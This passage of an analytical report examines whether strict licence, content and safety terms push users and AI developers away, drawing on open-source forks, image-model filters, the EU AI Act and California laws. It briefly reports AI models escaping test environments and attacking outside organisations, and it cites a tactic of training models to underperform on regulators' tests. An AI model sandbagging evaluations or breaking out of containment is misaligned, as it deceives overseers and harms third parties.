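These figures are about developers, and we know much less about how many users moved. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had received slightly more commits than Redis in almost every month since the fork, but cautioned that commits don't measure use. RedMonk is an analyst firm whose clients include Amazon and Google.

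Redis aimed its new terms at large cloud providers, and the companies that backed Valkey, a fork of Redis, were among its most capable users. The cloud providers stood to lose a whole line of business and could easily pay a few engineers to maintain a fork, while a small firm running Redis on its own computers had much less reason to leave. The fork is therefore limited evidence that strict terms drive away the most capable users, because a safety term would create the same incentive only if it threatened a large part of a strong company's revenue.

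Elastic and Redis both eventually added an open-source licence again, the copyleft AGPL. This did not end the split between Redis and its fork, Valkey. According to Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance*, contributors to Redis still have to sign an agreement that lets the company change the licence again. Redis had promised in 2018 to keep its original licence, so outsiders had good reason to doubt a second promise.

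Most licence changes don't lead to a lasting fork. Foster counts about 18 projects that companies have moved away from open-source licences since 2018, but only five lasting forks, all caused by these three companies' decisions. The famous cases therefore make forks look more common than they are.

### When image models became stricter

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion image generators are a closer comparison because some of their restrictions concerned content. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data. Many users complained about the results and stayed with version 1.5, which had come out a month earlier.

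The filter was only part of the reason users rejected version 2.0. Stability AI had also replaced the component that interprets the user's text with one that was worse at imitating particular artists. Someone who missed those styles could have rejected the new version without caring about sexual images. Version 1.5 stayed in use for an unusually long time. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) confirms that Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, still offered it for making images in July 2025.

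Filtering doesn't always drive users away. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, said filtered data had also made SDXL, a 2023 model, worse at drawing bodies, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. Yet SDXL became the base for Pony Diffusion V6, a popular model for drawing cartoon and fantasy characters. Its creator wrote in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7... I mean V6.9!* that Pony and its derivatives had more downloads on Civitai than the base SDXL models. Users could train a filtered model on whatever it lacked, so they had less reason to abandon it.

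When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024, users posted pictures it had generated of people with mangled hands and upside-down bodies. Many blamed the company for filtering explicit images out of the training data. 404 Media couldn't confirm this, but the company later admitted that the model had problems with "body poses and words" that were too rare in its training data. If the filtering was responsible, a safety measure drove some users away by making the model worse at ordinary pictures. Better training data might have kept those users without allowing anything the filter was meant to prevent.

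The licence caused a separate dispute. It limited users on the cheapest commercial plan to 6,000 images a month and left unclear what rights Stability AI had over derivatives. Five days after the release, Civitai temporarily banned the model, along with any model trained on its images. Maier feared that a future owner of Stability AI, which was in financial trouble, could demand fees or force the site to remove thousands of models. Civitai and two other makers of image software also started the Open Model Initiative to develop freely licensed alternatives.

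Stability AI revised the licence within weeks. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Stability AI Community License Agreement 2024* (2024) dates the new text to 5 July. In its *License Update*, the company removed the limit on images and made commercial use free for anyone with annual revenue below $1 million. It also promised not to make users delete their derivatives unless they broke the law, the licence or its acceptable use policy. The company thus relaxed the commercial terms but kept the safety terms. Civitai later offered the model again, which suggests the safety terms hadn't been the main obstacle.

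AstraliteHeart, the creator of Pony Diffusion, had hoped to build version 7 on Stable Diffusion 3. AstraliteHeart worried mainly about commercial terms, because Stability AI hadn't answered requests for a licence covering the project. AstraliteHeart called the use policy "reasonable and welcome", but feared that the company might enforce it arbitrarily to control what kinds of models people could make.

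Even after the revision, AstraliteHeart chose a different base model, AuraFlow. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* cites AuraFlow's understanding of prompts and its Apache 2.0 licence, which suited plans to earn money from Pony. The post calls Stable Diffusion 3 "underwhelming" and doesn't mention its use policy. Quality and commercial freedom therefore seem to have mattered more than safety terms, although the earlier fear of arbitrary enforcement may have contributed.

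In July 2025, Stability AI banned the use of its newer models for sexually explicit content. Civitai removed those models from its image generator and took down fewer than 6,000 explicit images. This time the safety term was clearly the cause of the removal. But Civitai lost little, because the 563 derivatives it also removed from the generator had "seen very limited use". The ban didn't cover version 1.5 or SDXL, so users who wanted explicit images could keep using those older models.

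### AI Dungeon's filter

The most direct case of users leaving over a content rule is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. In April 2021 its developer, Latitude, added a filter against sexual content involving children after OpenAI found such stories and asked it to act. Many players objected, and a rival called NovelAI launched within months, promising privacy and far fewer restrictions.

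Some players may have wanted the forbidden content, but players also had other reasons to leave. The filter blocked innocent stories, such as those that mentioned a child's age or the age of a laptop. Latitude's staff could read private stories that the filter had flagged, and a security flaw had exposed players' stories around the same time. Latitude might have lost far fewer players with a more accurate filter and better privacy.

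NovelAI also shows that some users will accept a weaker model to escape restrictions. Its early models came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and had at most 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3 model. Freedom and privacy could make up for some loss of quality in interactive fiction, but a company using AI to write software would probably find that loss much harder to accept.

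### What a successful fork needs

Users can only fork software or a model if they already have a copy. OpenSearch started from Elasticsearch 7.10.2 and Valkey from Redis 7.2.4, whose older licences still allowed forking. Stable Diffusion users had copies of version 1.5 on their own computers. AI Dungeon's players could not copy GPT-3, which ran on OpenAI's servers, so they needed a different model.

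A fork also needs skilled people who will keep working on it. They don't have to come from the original project, as OpenTofu shows, but somebody usually has to pay them. More than 100 companies supported the OpenTofu manifesto, but only 11 organisations provided regular contributors in the first year, and employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the new lines. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the new lines in OpenSearch's first year. Their share had fallen to 63% in the year before Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

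Volunteers can still maintain ordinary software because the work divides into small pieces. One person can fix a bug in an evening, and everyone else's work remains useful. The old code also contains nearly everything the next version needs.

Volunteers can further train a model whose weights are published, and thousands do, but a much more capable model usually needs a new training run, and most of the money is spent before anyone knows how good the result will be. Developers also rarely publish their training data and methods with the weights, so people who fork a model may not be able to repeat the original run, let alone improve on it.

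Hobbyists don't have nearly enough computing power for such a run. Suppose a good gaming graphics card can sustain 5×10^13 operations a second. One card would then need more than 300,000 years to match the roughly 5×10^26 operations that went into xAI's Grok 4. Ten thousand volunteers with one card each would need about 32 years, even if their cards worked together perfectly, which home internet connections are far too slow to allow.

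AuraFlow, a smaller model, came from a small group of engineers supported by fal, a company that runs AI models for customers. But adapting such a model can still strain a small team. In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, Pony Diffusion's creator explains that the team hadn't felt strong enough to build its own base model. The team instead trained AuraFlow on about 10 million images. Users waited 18 months, and the result still fell short of what the team had hoped for.

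The companies that could afford to train a new frontier model have little need to fork someone else's. Everyone else can keep using the old weights, which gradually fall behind newer models, or switch to another company's model. So a developer that tightens its safety terms is less likely to lose users to a volunteer fork than to a rival offering a similar model on looser terms.

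## Have EU rules driven leading AI companies away?

The EU's AI Act applies to any model a developer sells in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so a developer that dislikes the Act can avoid it only by giving up European customers. The Act is therefore the best test so far of whether binding safety terms drive leading developers out of a large market.

### What the Act requires

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

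The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties for developers of such models, which include evaluating the model, protecting it against cyberattacks and reporting incidents. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold amount of compute.

Some strong open-weight models may fall below it. According to DeepSeek's technical report, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

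6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. The Commission can still classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but the strictest duties don't apply to it automatically.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The better-known 7% maximum applies to banned uses of AI. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

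Suppose a company has annual revenue of 100, including 20 from the EU. The largest possible fine is 3, while leaving would cost it 20 every year, so a fine alone is unlikely to drive it out. It might prefer to pay the fine if complying cost more than 3, but the Commission can also take its model off the market.

Small firms risk fines that are larger relative to their turnover. The maximum fine is €15 million for any firm with worldwide turnover below €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half its turnover.

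The Commission may struggle to find violations that companies don't report themselves. Its new enforcement team launched with 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Developers that expect weak enforcement have less reason to comply with the rules or to leave the EU because of them.

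### Can a developer keep its customers and avoid the Act?

A foreign developer can fall under the Act even if it sells nothing in the EU. As Yew and colleagues explain, the Act also covers companies whose AI systems produce output that people use there. Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU.

A developer can keep its model out of the EU, but another company may then take on the provider's duties. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a developer clearly rules out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider.

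Yew and colleagues describe subtler ways a company could keep European customers while avoiding duties under EU rules. It could run its AI abroad and have a person there act on the results, then argue that Europeans received only that person's decision. It could also train a small model to imitate a large one, which might keep the small model under the compute threshold. Or it could train a model to do badly on regulators' tests, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only during testing.

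Leading labs would find it hard to use the last two methods on their best models, because they can't easily convince regulators that a model is weak while telling customers it is the best available. The Act's research exemption is probably more useful to them. It doesn't clearly exclude research by companies, so a lab could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it is still testing.

Leading labs gain very little by shopping among EU countries for an easier regulator, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. The national sandboxes are mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* points out that a sandbox can't relax the rules, and that completing one doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies. Companies may prefer to skip sandboxes.

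### Who signed the Code of Practice?

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties under the AI Act and must show in some other way that they meet them.

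By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The table shows the leading developers' choices alongside the July 2026 benchmark index and Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity in December 2025.

| Developer | Position on the Code, September 2026 | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | First on the benchmark index |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | One point behind Anthropic, and first of five labs in computing capacity |
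| Google | Signed in full | Second in computing capacity |
| Meta | Refused | Fourth in computing capacity |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Fifth in computing capacity, but the largest known training run |
| Moonshot | Not a signatory | Three points behind Anthropic on the index |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not signatories | Makers of leading open-weight models |

The other full signatories include Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. The two companies at the top of the benchmark index signed everything, as did the three with the most computing capacity, so the objection that only unimportant developers will accept safety terms is wrong here.

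xAI's decision is especially informative because it separates safety terms from the rest. In July 2025 the company said that parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. But it accepted the chapter on safety, which asks the most of developers like xAI.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported Meta's refusal to sign alongside the first list of signatories. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His criticism covers the whole Code, so it doesn't show whether Meta would have signed the safety chapter alone.

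The Chinese developers' absence from the list of signatories is harder to interpret, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba may be complying in other ways, relying on exemptions or ignoring the Act. A company that offers open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold has little to gain from signing, since the safety chapter doesn't apply to it and the Act exempts many open-source models from some of the other duties. Europeans can also still download the models.

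The number of full signatories has fallen from the 26 Euronews reported in August 2025. But every large company named in that report is still on the list, so the companies no longer listed were probably less prominent. Some may never have built a general-purpose model.

### Threats, delays and withheld products

When companies blame "regulation" for holding back a product, they may mean AI law, data protection, liability or intellectual property. Chappidi and Singh group these reasons in one category, but the table lists them separately.

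| Case | What happened | Main reason given or suggested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Threatened to leave, then withdrew the threat | Draft AI Act |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Reached the EU two months after most countries | Privacy law |
| Meta's AI assistant, 2024 | Postponed until March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024 | Arrived five months after the US launch | Competition law |
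| Meta's multimodal Llama models, since 2024 | Licence excludes people and companies based in the EU | Privacy law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, December 2024 | Arrived nearly three months after the US launch | No clear reason given |

The AI Act was the stated reason in only one of these cases. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He was worried that the draft would classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later, he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

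Lawmakers later chose separate rules for general-purpose models, so OpenAI never had to comply with the version it had objected to. Its threat to leave may have contributed to that change, or lawmakers may have made it anyway. But OpenAI withdrew the threat before it knew what the final law would require, which suggests it was never close to leaving.

OpenAI withheld Sora from the UK and Switzerland as well as the EU. Neither country has an equivalent of the AI Act, so something else probably caused at least part of the delay. Apple said the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, could force it to open its devices to rivals in ways that weakened users' privacy and security.

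Meta has come closest to leaving. Since Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it has refused to license its multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, to people and companies based in the EU. The restriction affected only some Llama 3.2 models, but European companies couldn't license any Llama 4 models because all of them are multimodal. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios reported that the problem was how to train on Europeans' data under privacy law, not the AI Act.

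Meta's other releases support that explanation. In July 2024 it allowed Europeans to use Llama 3.1 405B, a text model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the Act's systemic-risk threshold. Two months later it withheld from them multimodal models with only 11 and 90 billion parameters. If the Act's safety duties had been the obstacle, Meta should have been more reluctant to release the larger model. But the Irish privacy regulator had already asked Meta, in June 2024, to postpone training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

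The licence also lets Europeans use products that contain these models, as long as the company that built the product is based outside the EU. So Meta may not have excluded the EU clearly enough to pass its duties on to other companies. The question isn't urgent, because the European Commission says models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These cases fit the larger count by GovAI, which attributed more delays to data protection law than to any other regulation. Other EU laws can also affect leading developers over issues that look like AI safety. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, over sexualised images made with Grok. If X withdrew Grok from Europe over this case, people might wrongly blame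 the AI Act.

### The first investigations

The AI Act's first serious enforcement cases involve the two companies at the top of the benchmark index. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

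Both companies initially cooperated without being forced to. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

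Other developers received requests too. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its new powers. Mätzler calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative". Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission skipped some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

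On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing both companies' replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment. The reports mention no threat by either company to leave the EU.

AI companies may not need to leave the EU to avoid a penalty. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a developer could follow every rule for its released models while some of its most dangerous work remained outside the Act. That would be a bigger problem for the EU than losing a few products, because the companies would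 have no reason to draw attention to it by leaving.

### Mostly compliance, with one refusal

No leading developer is known to have left the EU because of the AI Act's safety duties. Several have delayed products, but mostly because of privacy law. Meta refused to sign the Code and restricted its Llama licence, yet it launched its AI assistant in Europe in March 2025, when it already knew what the Act would require.

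Meta's behaviour fits the theory that alternatives matter most. It rejected the voluntary Code, which it could do without losing customers, but stayed in the EU market, where the law applies to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could also have refused the Code and kept their European customers, but they signed, apparently because they thought the legal certainty outweighed the burden of the commitments.

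Signing may have required few changes, because all three companies had published their own frameworks for managing severe risks before the Code existed. Downs and colleagues argued that we can learn little from high participation in a treaty if its terms don't require much change. But Meta and xAI had also published frameworks and made different choices, so existing practice can't be the whole explanation.

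The Commission's powers under the Act are only four months old, and it has not yet used them to fine anyone over a general-purpose model. So far companies have had to produce documents and answer questions, which any leading developer can manage. An order to withdraw a flagship model or delay its release would be a far greater burden, and none of them has yet had to choose between obeying such an order and leaving.

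## Have US labs fled safety laws or asked for stricter ones?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. If safety laws drive developers away, California should be one of the first places to lose them, because a company can move to Texas without giving up the US market.

### A strict bill and a milder law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), if a model caused serious harm, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of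 the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

OpenAI warned in August 2024 that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that developers couldn't avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to any developer doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, but his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

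A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first state bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, but the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they assessed each new model for catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers above the computing threshold must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

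SB 53 does not set a safety standard that models must meet. Legislators also weakened the bill before it passed by removing independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

### Did anyone leave?

No public record shows a developer moving its headquarters, research or releases out of California because of SB 53. In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (Fan, 2026) counted 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. California startups had also received 51% of US AI startup funding in the year to mid-2025. Fan works for the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed SB 53 and had little reason to hide departures. But the funding figures end before SB 53 passed,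 so they can only show that the fight over SB 1047 hadn't driven investors away.

xAI might look like an exception, because it now belongs to SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas. But when Elon Musk announced SpaceX's move in July 2024, he blamed a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity. A month later he came out in favour of SB 1047.

The clearest case of a company linking a move to an AI law is Palantir's. PYMNTS reports that the data analytics company moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in 2026, after naming Colorado's AI law as a possible burden in its securities filings. That law is mainly about discrimination by AI systems, and Palantir doesn't build frontier models. The company had also moved from California to Denver in 2020, before either state had such a law.

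Developers would gain little by leaving California to escape SB 53. The law defines them by the computing power they use and the revenue they earn, not by where their offices are, so it would probably still cover a lab that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers. Other states have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that the law inspired frameworks in New York and Illinois.

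SB 53 is also easy to comply with. The Carnegie report describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting the government check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Since SB 53 is mild enough for supporters of free markets to endorse, developers' response to it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a strict law.

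Threats to leave had more effect than any actual departure. *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) reports that California's technology companies told politicians in 2025 that they would leave if the state passed restrictive AI laws. Activists told Wong that the tactic seemed to have worked, because some politicians weakened or dropped their proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones became law. Because the strictest bills failed, we can't tell whether the labs would have stayed under SB 1047.

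### Could a lab leave the country?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a lab could escape more rules by moving abroad than by moving to Texas, but that the US government could stop it from leaving. To become independent of the US, a lab would have to move its chips, money, staff and model weights. Taking chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns them, so the government could forbid it. The president could also use emergency economic powers to block payments and freeze assets.

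A lab couldn't leave the US secretly. Smugglers often move AI chips a few thousand at a time, whereas a leading lab would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. It couldn't easily rebuild elsewhere either. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the US, and the government could press chipmakers not to supply a lab that had left. Major international banks would probably refuse to deal with the lab because they need access to the American market.

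A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* objected that export rules may not cover model weights, and that a company could move to Europe and still rent American data centres. Such a move would work for a company that only wants a foreign address, but the US government can still put pressure on the company through the owners of the data centres it rents.

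The first point looked stronger before June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. The order didn't cover American users, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

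The government's letter didn't explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities.

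Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's legal basis was its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets it require a licence for particular exports. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use of export law as unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog noted that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

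Anthropic could have challenged the order on those grounds, but it complied the same day. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The company had lost sales of its two best models for almost three weeks. In its statement, it called the order a misunderstanding and didn't threaten to leave.

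It is hard to imagine Anthropic leaving the United States now. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the company listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so it also has public shareholders to answer to. A threat to leave the country would therefore be a weak argument against a federal safety law. Labs could more credibly threaten to leave California, because the federal government has no obvious reason to stop a lab from moving to Texas.

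### Labs begin to ask for more

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The law hadn't required OpenAI to disclose its models' attack on Hugging Face the month before.

Earlier lobbying may have helped create this gap. Under SB 53, a developer has to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. Legislators had responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A broader definition might have covered the Hugging Face attack.

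OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. But it defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition describes what had just happened at Hugging Face. It would leave out, for example, a model that deceived its own developer without attacking anyone else.

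In September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose stronger safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Anthropic replied in October that the state should be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model. A court order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (2026). Anthropic also wanted outside auditors, paid from a state-run fund, to work inside leading labs.

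On 18 November Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency powers to shut down AI systems and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that California's attorney general had sued OpenAI two days earlier over the Hugging Face attack.

Leaders of four companies then called for limits at almost the same time. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. That week Mustafa Suleyman, the head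 of Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report all four statements in *AI leaders beg*.

Not every leading company has joined in. Meta wasn't among the companies VandeHei and Allen quoted, and in 2025 it set up political funds to support state candidates who opposed strict AI laws. Brockman himself helped fund a similar group that year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Smaller companies and their investors also welcomed the federal government's hands-off approach in October, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

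### Why would a lab ask for regulation?

The simplest explanation is that the labs are worried about their own models. OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 right after its models attacked another company. Some of the proposals would also seriously disadvantage the strongest labs. A wait of 60 to 90 days would most hurt labs that rely heavily on their newest model for research, and a limit on intelligence would let weaker rivals catch up.

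But a lab risks little by asking for a strict law until a legislature passes it. Amodei called for oversight on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House by the end of that month, but Congress had passed no such law by December. Companies under pressure from courts and regulators also have a reason to sound responsible.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve his company's interests. Sacks argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of these rules but small developers can't. That is a fair concern about any law that doesn't exempt small developers, but it also suggests that large labs can afford to stay.

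SB 53's burden would fall hardest on mid-sized labs, not on startups. If its main duties cost $5 million a year, for example, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. A startup below the revenue threshold wouldn't have to pay that cost.

Chinese developers are a more plausible target. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that American labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models are reducing their commercial lead. Some rules could hurt these rivals without naming them. For example, a developer can't meet a duty to shut down a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

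Yet SB 53 does little to burden such rivals, because training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the law's computing threshold. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to burden cheap competitors, it should have asked California to lower the threshold, but its August request concerned only frontier models.

The details of the proposals better support another explanation, that the labs accept regulation but want a say in who can stop them and who checks their work.

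| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The developer, or the attorney general through a court | Mandatory audits |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | No new power | None required |
| OpenAI's advice to California, October 2026 | The developer | Auditors inside labs |
| Anthropic's letter to California, October 2026 | The attorney general, through a court | Auditors inside labs, paid from a state-run fund |
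| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | The Commerce Department, through a court | Registered evaluators, whom labs can pay |
| Newsom's proposals, November 2026 | The state, in an emergency | Mandatory outside oversight |

Anthropic's draft bill leaked the day after the date on its letter to Newsom, and it was noticeably weaker than what the letter proposed. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it convinced a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that the draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, so it could have cancelled some of what Anthropic was asking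 California to adopt.

Safety advocates objected most strongly to the draft's rules for evaluators and its limits on blocking a model. Evaluators would not need a licence, and labs could pay them directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Lerner and Tirole's model implies something similar, since a famous lab has little need for a strict certifier. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

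The limits on blocking also have a less cynical explanation. In June Anthropic had lost its two best models because of a letter that arrived without warning. It said then that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law. A company with that experience might want courts involved even if it sincerely believes some models are too dangerous to release.

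OpenAI also seems to prefer a single federal law. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint in June for writing state rules such as SB 53 into federal law and then barring states from adding their own. A lab that dislikes California's rules would spend far less on persuading Congress to override them than on moving, and it would keep all its customers.

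So the labs' requests are partly sincere, but they are poor evidence that the labs would accept any strict law. OpenAI didn't support court orders to block models, and Anthropic supported them only at the federal level and under narrow conditions. Newsom's emergency shutdown power would be a much harder test of their willingness. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

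## Do labs give up their own safety commitments when rivals do not match them?

Most leading labs have published a frontier safety framework, which sets out a company's own rules for when a model needs extra protection before the company trains or releases it. A lab can rewrite its framework if its board agrees, so a developer that finds its own terms too burdensome can change them instead of moving, forking or withdrawing a product.

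### How a framework works

A safety framework sets out which protections a dangerous capability requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, required a set of protections called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The security had to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the model's weights, but it did not have to stop a foreign state targeting Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5–10% of its employees.

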